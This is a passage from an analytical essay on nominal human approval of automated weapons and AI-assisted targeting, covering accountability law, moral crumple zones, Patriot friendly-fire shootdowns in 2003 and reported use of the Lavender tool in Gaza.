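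In missile defence, the "appropriate" standard allows an operator who only presses a button. The United States named Phalanx, the Aegis ship-defence system and Patriot as cases where less human involvement might be more appropriate, because the machine hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The Department of Defense also requires no senior review for supervised defences that target objects, when they protect bases, vehicles or ships from sudden or massed attacks. On this reasoning the operator's press is acceptable but pointless, and the army might as well remove the button and keep only a way to stop the gun.

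Moyes had reached much the same practical result in the House of Lords, but only for users who understand and limit what the weapon will do. If a crew switched on a missile defence system without knowing that it could mistake an airliner for a missile, a "meaningful" standard would rule out the arrangement. An "appropriate" standard would rule it out only if the army decided that the presence of airliners called for more judgement. The department's training rules might well lead the army to decide that, but the word "appropriate" would not require it to.

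The same flexibility could also work against the button-presser in the town, because the United States could hold that an attack among civilians needs far more judgement than a reflexive press involves. But the United States also expects that, as autonomous functions improve, using them will be more appropriate than manual control in more situations. A software update could therefore make an operator's inadequate approval acceptable, even though the operator does exactly the same thing as before. "Sufficient" has the same problem whenever the aim is accuracy. The update would not make the approval "meaningful" as Article 36 understood the term, because the operator still wouldn't know what they were approving.

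## The nominal operator as cover and as scapegoat

An operator who doesn't know what they are approving can still take the blame for it. Critics therefore object to nominal approval even where removing it would not change which targets an army hits. Their argument about accountability has five steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it.
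2. A nominal approver lacks the knowledge, the control, or both.
3. So it is unfair to blame a nominal approver for a wrongful strike.
4. The log still shows the approval as that person's decision.
5. So anyone who looks for the person who decided on the strike will find someone they cannot fairly blame.

*Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on giving autonomous weapons their orders in advance, lists three conditions for fair blame that are familiar in moral philosophy: agency over one's decisions, knowledge of the circumstances, and the capacity to act as one intends. The operator with the light and the button does not have the necessary knowledge, and the officer who may not refuse lacks the capacity to act.

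*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon meets the control condition because they could have chosen not to, even if the weapon then kills the wrong person. By the same reasoning, the operator with the light is in control, but only of whether the weapon fires. That might justify blaming the operator for firing without knowing the target, but not for choosing to hit a school bus.

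The claim that every nominal approver lacks knowledge or control is easier to attack, because a reviewer who clicks through out of habit had the means to give a real approval and deserves some of the blame. The argument against blaming nominal approvers therefore applies only to those who could not reasonably have done better, and we can't identify them from a log of button presses.

### How one approval can serve both purposes

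An approval gives an institution cover when the institution answers questions about a strike by pointing to the human who approved it, and the questions stop, so nobody is held responsible for the deaths. That human becomes a scapegoat when the institution or the public punishes them for what was mainly the system's failure.

The same operator can serve as both cover and scapegoat. Suppose that an army's software marks a minibus as carrying fighters, an officer approves the strike after fifteen seconds, and six civilians die. The next day a spokesman tells reporters that a trained officer reviewed and approved the target. This is true, and reporters take it to mean that somebody weighed the evidence, so they don't ask about the software. Eight months later a newspaper publishes video of children boarding the minibus. The army now announces that the officer broke procedure by failing to verify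 the target, and disciplines them. Both statements rely on the same log entry. The army keeps using the software and still gives officers fifteen seconds to review a target.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian deaths caused by teams of soldiers and AI, anticipates both outcomes. Armies may fail to assign responsibility because an operation was too complex, or they may assign it unfairly to manage the political fallout. The paper's military example is the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military punished personnel afterward, but according to the paper, nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. The attack came from a crewed gunship, so the case is evidence of how armies distribute blame but not of how autonomous weapons affect that.

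### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave the operator's position its best-known name. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, took the term from the crumple zones in cars, which collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology. Elish developed the idea from civilian accidents.

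At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and the coolant drained away. Valves that a worker had left closed two days earlier blocked the backup supply, and nothing in the control room showed they were closed. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Elish found that newspapers, relying on press releases from the plant, the governor and the regulator, mostly blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. The plant's managers had known about trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks.

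Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. One of them raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, which then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors.

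Elish's most recent case was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could be charged. The driver may have been watching a television programme, so she was not simply a victim of bad design. When Elish published, the driver still faced a possible manslaughter charge.

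Elish does not deny that operators made mistakes at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, but she finds that they were blamed out of proportion to their control. Her evidence, press coverage and official reports about a few famous accidents, shows that this can happen but not how often. She wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and left legal liability aside.

Elish included a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose, so they repeated the treatment. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public slowly, after months of investigation, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault except from patients who complained of pain. One case can't establish which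 of these mattered more. But if the technicians' obvious helplessness protected them, an operator with only a light and a button may be a poor scapegoat. An operator with live video, a confidence score, a stop button and fifteen seconds looks much more like someone who could have prevented the strike.

Later events in the Air France case suggest that time matters. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter and "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court cited the known icing problem and the pilots' inadequate training. Both companies said they would appeal. The ruling reversed an acquittal, came almost seventeen years after the crash, and depended on flight recorders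 that investigators had recovered from the seabed. When an army bombs a minibus, it usually holds all the equivalent evidence itself.

Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because it also makes the technology appear faultless. Under aviation rules, a certified autopilot counts as functioning correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover then counts as the pilot's failure. An army could similarly certify targeting software as a tool that proposes targets for a human to verify. Every wrong strike would then count as a failure of verification. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which covers teams of humans and drone swarms in disasters, directly connects the crumple zone to rubber-stamping, using the example of an operator blamed for approving a medical triage category they had no means to check.

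### Guilt in a war crimes trial

A war crimes prosecutor has to establish what an operator was thinking, while a newspaper or a disciplinary board can blame the operator without doing so. *Mind the Gap* (2015), published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, explains that a crime needs both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind. A weapon with no human in the loop might carry out the act but could not have the state of mind. The person who deployed it would be directly guilty only if they meant it to commit a crime. Human Rights Watch concluded that in most cases nobody would be criminally liable, and it called for a ban on such weapons.

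Requiring an approver may not close this gap, because the human who performed the act may lack the state of mind that a war crime requires. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the First Additional Protocol requires the accused to have attacked civilians "wilfully", and that the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires them to have done so "intentionally". Both cover an approver who wants to kill civilians or is virtually certain that the attack will hit them. An approver who trusted the system in good faith believed that the target was military, and so may not be guilty of any crime. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the same gap when a human relies on an algorithm. Failing to verify a target can breach the duty to take precautions. SIPRI points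 out that this breach is not itself a war crime, though prosecutors might use it as evidence of intent.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that soldiers have always had this excuse. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, so autonomous weapons matter only if they widen the accountability gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Heller is right about the excuse, but there is reason to expect a wider gap. The soldier formed the mistaken belief by looking at the vehicle, whereas a nominal approver relies on software, which can lead the approver into honest mistakes as fast as it proposes targets.

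The approver's good faith can also protect the commander, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate that the commander knew or had reason to know about. A robot can't commit a crime or be punished for one, and Human Rights Watch added that its commander may be unable to foresee, stop or effectively control what it does. A human approver removes much of this difficulty, because a commander can question, train, restrain and punish a person. But an approver who acted in good faith hasn't committed the crime that command responsibility requires.

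Victims would find it hard to sue instead, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch reports that the government's immunity for combat activities defeated a lawsuit by the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Manufacturers have a similar immunity. They are also protected when the government has approved precise specifications for a weapon, but probably not if the military "rubber stamped" the contractor's design. American law thus already distinguishes real from nominal approval of weapon designs, though not of strikes.

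States are easier to hold responsible than individuals. SIPRI says that the general rules of state responsibility do not require any individual to be at fault, although a particular obligation may. Human Rights Watch agrees that blaming the state would be relatively easy, but wants individuals to answer for war crimes because it thinks personal punishment both deters people and recognises the wrong done to victims.

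### Operators who know that the approval is empty

Good faith is a weaker defence for an operator who knows they have approved hundreds of targets without checking any. They may not know that a particular target is civilian, but they know they are risking people's lives. That is a good moral reason to blame nominal approvers for vouching for checks they didn't make, particularly if they could have refused or complained.

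Whether the operator is also a criminal depends on which law applies. Lawyers distinguish the stricter forms of intent from recklessness and from *dolus eventualis*, a related form of intent in which someone foresees a harmful result and accepts the risk. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the International Criminal Court excluded both recklessness and *dolus eventualis* in the Katanga case. SIPRI treats the question as unsettled across legal systems.

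Suppose the 20 misidentified targets in the earlier list of 200 are civilians, and an operator who knows the error rate approves the whole list. The operator is certain that some of the attacks will hit civilians, but the chance for any one target is only 10%. The operator therefore has the near-certainty that counts as intent if a court treats the whole list as one decision, but not if it judges each attack separately. Campaigners want human judgement for each attack, but judging guilt attack by attack would help this operator escape conviction.

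Many operators would not meet the looser standard. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, says that *dolus eventualis* could be missing in most cases where humans and machines work together, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide. An operator with automation bias may never foresee the risk. The recklessness reply therefore applies to cynical operators but not to trusting ones, who are just as bad at stopping a wrongful strike.

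The weapon's design also affects an operator's legal risk. Two operators with the same fifteen seconds and the same poor information could face different risks if one had to approve the attack and the other had to veto it, because approving is an act and failing to veto is an omission. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but targets a bus full of civilians. SIPRI reports that it is unsettled whether failing to stop such an attack counts as committing a war crime, and that the Rome Statute's drafters could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that liability for omissions seems limited to crimes defined by their result, such as the Protocol's, which require death or injury.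 The Rome Statute instead punishes directing the attack.

### Commanders who set the pace

A commander who orders one officer to clear 180 targets an hour has allowed 20 seconds for each. The commander chose that pace, could change it, and can work out that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage in 20 seconds. So the commander has the knowledge and control that fair blame requires, at least for the decision to run the process this way. This is the better of the two replies because the commander is properly to blame and the operator had no choice.

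The commander's responsibility is harder to turn into a conviction. The commander may also believe that the software is accurate, in which case he or she lacks the intent needed for direct guilt. Reports of earlier unlawful strikes might count as the "sufficiently alarming" information that obliges a commander to investigate, but command responsibility would still require that a subordinate committed a crime. Bo notes that many lawyers see the commander's liability as a way to close the accountability gap, and that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. She expects that courts will have to rely more on what people could foresee and on failures of supervision.

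It can also be unclear whether the commander or the staff is responsible. Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of ordinary air strikes, in which the person preparing the target may feel pressured to give an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes the estimate was sound and within the permitted limit. Each can blame the other or the intelligence. A nominal approver adds to this chain the person whose name is easiest to find.

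The commander's responsibility therefore doesn't refute the accountability argument, but it shows that "nobody is to blame" is the wrong conclusion to draw from it. Someone often is to blame, and the record of a human approval leads investigators to somebody else.

### Whether fair accountability requires real control

The chair's draft for the treaty talks stated that humans must always remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. Article 36 replied in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* that accountability is fair only if users can be meaningfully responsible for what their weapons do, and that this requires meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots went further in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), telling the GGE that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control.

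Article 36's narrower claim follows from the condition for fair blame, provided that "control" includes knowledge, as it does in Article 36's own definition. If users lack either control or knowledge, it is unfair to hold them responsible for the weapon's effects. But a government could respond by no longer blaming users, instead of giving them control. The draft rules out that response by requiring that humans remain accountable. Even then, the person with control could be the commander who chose the area, the target profile and the pace, so it does not follow that whoever gives the final approval must have control.

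The broader claim doesn't follow, because a state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual controlled it. Stop Killer Robots could answer that only personal accountability is "meaningful", but it would need to defend that view, as Human Rights Watch did. Real control doesn't guarantee accountability either. An officer with an hour to decide, a full file and the right to refuse may still approve an unlawful strike, and won't be held accountable if the army never investigates.

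## Human approval in air defence and AI-assisted targeting

Critics of nominal approval rely on a few real cases. The best documented are from air defence, where crews have worked with automatic weapons for decades. The most disturbing case is from Gaza, but there is much less evidence for it.

### Twenty-eight air defence systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international politics scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that armies had already removed human control from some targeting decisions before diplomats began debating the subject. They published the work with the NGO Drone Wars UK and used it to call for new law. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had operated. Eleven were short-range weapons such as Phalanx, eleven were wider-area systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome, and six were built to stop ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts also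 studied four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts built the catalogue from public material, including manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' fact sheets and press reports. They warn that manufacturers may overstate or understate what a weapon can do, and that companies use "autonomous" to mean different things. Outsiders also rarely know the rules of engagement, which determine how crews may use a weapon's automatic functions. Bode and Watts therefore call their entries indicative, not definite.

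They could not watch crews at work, so they used two indirect measures of the pressure on operators: how quickly a system in automatic mode can engage a target after detecting it, and how many targets it can handle at once. Several of the short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds. Russia's S-400 needs nine or ten and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Nobody can weigh up a target in six seconds, but these figures measure the system's speed and capacity, so they indicate the least time a crew might have rather than the time crews usually have.

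The findings on understanding and workload come mostly from the accidents. Operators did not know exactly how the software classified targets, and armies had not always told them about known faults. Automation also took over the routine work and left people to watch for failures. Bode and Watts call these remaining roles "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators had too little to do for hours and then far too much, and those who rarely handle a target gradually lose the skill needed to question the machine.

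New technology can also give operators more information. The manufacturer of the Crotale, a short-range system, says that an added infrared camera lets the operator see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. This is a sales claim, but a camera does give the operator some evidence independent of the radar.

Of the four systems involved in these accidents, only Patriot offers good evidence of people accepting a machine's wrong answer. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier, and commanders had repeatedly warned the crew of incoming cruise missiles. According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to get authorisation, could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system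 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, the operator was not approving a machine's proposal but made the mistake unaided, with almost no time or information. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew disregarded instruments that correctly showed the plane's change of altitude. It is unclear what mode the launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 was in.

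### Whether practice has lowered the standard

The study's boldest claim is that states that automated their air defences now tacitly accept a much smaller human role as appropriate. Bode and Watts infer this from how these states kept adding automation, one upgrade at a time, despite specialists' warnings about its effect on operators. They fear that this unspoken norm will undercut any treaty demanding meaningful control.

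American practice offers some support for this. Since 1987, US law has allowed ballistic missile defences to use lethal force only "by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but it does not define such a decision. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) wrote that officials and developers consider a similar requirement met even if it means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, so he writes as an insider, but he gives no survey or count to support this judgement. Bode and Watts also found the lower standard among campaigners. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control because they shoot at munitions within tight limits and a human can override them.

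But continued use doesn't prove that a state finds the arrangement appropriate in general. A navy may accept a six-second decision about a missile about to hit its ship but reject one for every other target, which is roughly the exception the campaigners made. The claim would be more convincing with an example of an army citing air defence to justify an equally small human role elsewhere. After the Patriot accidents, the US Air Force took the decision to fire away from the crews, which is also evidence against the claim.

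### The Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army first fielded in the 1980s. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence:

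1. Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, the Tornado began descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq.
2. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol appeared on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them.
3. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no response.
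4. They had about one minute to decide. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and they fired in self-defence.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the misclassification and the Tornado's destruction. That interval includes the missile's flight, so we can't tell from it how long the crew had to think.

The RAF's board of inquiry found contributory causes on both sides. The computer's criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for a second,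 unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their exercises had not focused on spotting false alarms.

A defender of the crew can point out that they did check before firing. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew also believed a missile was about to hit them, and waiting for certainty could have killed them.

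The crew's check added very little. They queried the aircraft and got no reply, but the missing transponder reply was already one of the criteria the computer had used to classify the track as a missile. Someone with a view of the whole airspace might have provided independent evidence, but the crew had no link to such a person.

The crew had the authority to hold fire and perhaps enough time to do it safely, but nothing in their training or on their screen gave them a reason to. The board thought that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their approval was close to nominal mainly because they lacked information and understanding, rather than time. It was not entirely nominal, because a working transponder would have changed the outcome.

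### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before it fired. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This in effect added human approval to an automatic weapon. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

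Accounts differ on what the humans did. Hawley led the Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the accidents. The official account is a Central Command summary, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described.

| Question | Hawley | Central Command, as reported by The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system detect? | A missile that did not exist, produced by electromagnetic interference | The jet, which two batteries and a command centre all took for a missile |
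| What was the order? | To bring the launchers to ready, which the officer meant only as preparation | To launch two missiles |
| Why did the jet get hit? | The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the jet instead | It was the object they were aiming at |
| Was anyone punished? | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer | No disciplinary action |

The accounts in the last row could both be true, since the Army may not have followed its board's recommendation. The other differences are harder to reconcile. Hawley's explanation is more detailed and fits how the system works, but he published it fourteen years later. Central Command's version is official, but the summary didn't explain how operators confused a plane with a much faster missile.

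Each version describes a different failure of approval. In Hawley's version, the tactical director at battalion headquarters either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, so his order to get ready acted as an order to fire. He had the authority to stop the attack but didn't realise he was approving it. In Central Command's version, the people involved decided to fire. Reports from the two batteries made them "increasingly confident", although two units with the same kind of radar and software are not fully independent sources. This resembles the Tornado case, with agreement between machines replacing a check.

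According to Hawley, the board blamed the director for failing to abort after the launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Nathan White's father, himself a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold them responsible.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Including the two friendly aircraft, the crews made eleven engagements, two of which (18%) were wrong.

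Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, so a defender of Patriot can correctly say that it shot down only one flight in 20,500. That figure measures how dangerous it was for a pilot to fly near a Patriot battery. A crew about to fire can use the earlier figure, which is also correct, to judge how far to trust a symbol on the screen, but it depends heavily on the kind of war they are in.

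Suppose the system wrongly marks one friendly flight in 20,500 as a missile, which gives two false alarms in 41,000 flights. If the enemy fires only nine missiles, a crew that always believes the system will be wrong in two of eleven shots. If the enemy fires 900, the same crew and software will be wrong in two of 902, or about 0.2% of the time. The Defense Science Board likewise said that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, would be needed for heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

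There were probably more than two false alarms. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who accompanied Patriot batteries and described screens showing missiles that did not exist and American aircraft labelled as missiles. Since Patriot fired on only two aircraft, the crews or the limits on their launchers must have stopped some of these errors. This is evidence that human control in Patriot units had some value, but it is impossible to say how much without knowing how many false tracks the crews rejected, which the published inquiries don't give.

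The Army's training was part of the problem. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers' skills in tracking other air traffic had atrophied because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut crews' training and experience because it was so pleased with the automatic mode. He had warned against relying on that mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the accidents, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

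After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This restored a real human decision, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of combat. By then Iraq had no more missiles to fire, and the delay did no harm. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer than before and that similar errors kept appearing in tests.

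Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, where people checking each shot would be overwhelmed. But he argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require of the crew.

### Twenty seconds for a name on a list

Air defence crews have little time to decide because missiles are fast, but officers using Lavender, an Israeli targeting tool, reportedly had little time because of how their army organised the work.

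The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *Lavender* (+972 Magazine, 2024) that the Israeli army had used a tool of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, who were Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point. Lavender does not fire anything, so it is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

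The officers said that early in the war the army gave them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. Another source, "B.", quoted by Common Dreams from Abraham's article, said that a human had to spend only a few seconds verifying the target, and recalled that officers had made checks at first.

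The sources also said the army knew Lavender was only about 90% accurate at identifying militants. If that means one marked person in ten was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 such people. The figure's meaning is uncertain, however, because it depends on whom the army counted as a militant. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes the army's criteria as lax, and under stricter criteria the same list would contain more errors. Checking that the target is male would catch only the women who were wrongly marked.

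At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, the list would take around 12,300 hours, or roughly ten weeks for thirty officers. The army may never have intended to attack everyone on the list, and some targets move before a long review is finished. Still, more staff or a shorter list would have given officers more time for each name, whereas in air defence, adding operators does not delay an incoming missile. If the officers' account is accurate, their approvals were nominal because the army chose not to give them the time or require them to look at the evidence.

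### The Israeli army's denial

The Israeli army, or IDF, rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian, which had also reported on Lavender. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. According to the website SpaceWar, army spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that every target also needed the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field commander, who decided separately whether to attack.

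This is a serious defence if it is accurate, because a 20-second confirmation can be enough when other people have already established that the target is a fighter. But if the intelligence officer had checked only the target's sex, and the commander assumed that identification was finished, both approvals would depend on a score that neither person had examined.

The army's denial and the officers' allegations can both be true, because the army described what its directives required and the officers described what they did. In a later statement, the IDF called it "completely false" that its tools autonomously selected targets for attack or that it used them to strike unlawfully. +972 Magazine had itself written that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. It alleged that humans approved the targets without examining them, and saying that humans approve every target does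 not answer that allegation.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts at least partly consistent, but said they differ on whether anyone properly analysed and vetted a target after the machine's initial assessment. The public evidence doesn't settle this. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Abraham named none of his sources and that it could not verify their accounts. Soldiers describing possible war crimes have good reasons to stay anonymous, and their testimony includes details that an outsider would struggle to invent, but readers can't judge how typical these officers were or what other units did. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reported speed.

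*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence suggested the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody could fully assess the reported claims unless the army opened its systems to inspection. The army could answer part of the charge without opening its systems, by publishing how long its analysts spent on each proposed target and how many they rejected. Rejections alone prove little, so it would also have to publish how many people, among both the rejected and the approved, it later found had been wrongly marked as targets. It may never have tried to find this out for the people it bombed.

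## Science and technology studies of human-machine targeting

Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) examine how people make scientific knowledge and machines, and how those machines then affect what people can know and do. They usually describe cases closely, by watching people at work or tracing how a particular result came about. Their central idea about targeting is that a person's decisions are limited by the human-machine configuration, which is the arrangement of people, devices, data and procedures that determines what each can see and do. For example, even if the Israeli army had allowed its officers twenty minutes for each name on Lavender's list, they would still have been checking people whom software had already picked out, using data and criteria that others had chosen.

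### From a photocopier to a missile

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto before moving to Lancaster University. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which she later expanded into *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Sensible people got stuck because neither they nor the machine could detect enough about the other. The machine could detect only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. It could not detect their conversation about what had gone wrong, and they could not see why it was showing them a particular instruction.

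Suchman also argued in these books that a rule never fully specifies the action it calls for, so people have to work out how it applies to their situation. She took this argument to the CCW in April 2016 in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman 2016), pointing out that the First Additional Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers use judgement to apply this definition, whereas designers must specify in advance which conditions should trigger which action by a machine. She concluded that nobody could turn the rule of distinction into code. That contrast fits the software of 2016 better than today's general-purpose models, which can interpret a loosely worded instruction in a situation nobody described to them. Another claim in her briefing doesn't depend on how capable machines are. She wrote that autonomy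 is best understood as a capacity that particular configurations of people and technologies make possible, rather than something an individual person or machine has.

Weber and Suchman (2016) developed this claim at length in *Human–machine autonomies*. They wanted to strengthen the case against automated weapons by widening the debate's focus from the machine or the operator to the whole arrangement of people and machines. In their introduction, which the blog post *Crossing the line* reproduces, they treat agency and autonomy as effects of practices instead of attributes inherent in people or machines.

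The same post describes an experimental anti-ship missile that an American bomber launched off southern California. Pilots directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it cut communication with them and then selected one of three ships to attack. The Pentagon called it semi-autonomous and argued that humans were sufficiently represented in its targeting decisions. If autonomy were a property of the missile alone, it would be hard to say whether this one had it. An analyst following Weber and Suchman would instead ask what the crew knew about the three ships before the link ended, what engineers had programmed the software to look for, and whether anyone could respond if a ferry appeared.

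It is close to common sense that an analyst's ability to decide depends on the tools, contacts and authority available. The same analyst can decide more with live video, a phone line to a local patrol and the right to refuse than with only a name and a score. Weber and Suchman make the stronger claim that the capacity to act exists only within such arrangements. The case against nominal approval depends only on the weaker claim, so readers can accept that case without accepting Weber and Suchman's philosophy.

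### How an arrangement makes a target

If the configuration limits what an approver can decide, improving the final step may change little:

1. An approver judges a proposed target from what the screen and the file show.
2. What they show depends on where the army pointed its sensors, which categories engineers trained the software to recognise, and which cases earlier staff passed on.
3. The same choices determine which facts nobody recorded, including facts that would have counted against the target.
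4. So an approver can catch a mistake that conflicts with something in the file, but has little chance of catching a mistake that runs through the whole file.

Before an approver sees a person on the screen, sensors, categories and earlier decisions have already made that person a target. This problem differs from automation bias because it also affects approvers who distrust the software and check everything.

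In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Suchman argued that officials who praise the precision of American drones confuse hitting the point aimed at with aiming at the right person. A drone's missile may strike the house its operator selected, but its guidance system cannot establish who lives there. As an example of such praise, Suchman cited John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who said in 2012 that perhaps no earlier weapon had allowed the United States to distinguish more effectively between a terrorist and innocent civilians.

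Suppose an army aims at 100 people, 80 of whom are fighters, and its missiles hit 90% of the people they are aimed at, whether or not they are fighters. It hits 72 fighters and 18 others. If engineers then make the missiles perfectly accurate, the army hits 80 fighters and 20 others. It now hits two more of the wrong people, and the share of people hit who aren't fighters stays at 20%. More accurate missiles endanger fewer bystanders, but they don't protect people the army has misidentified.

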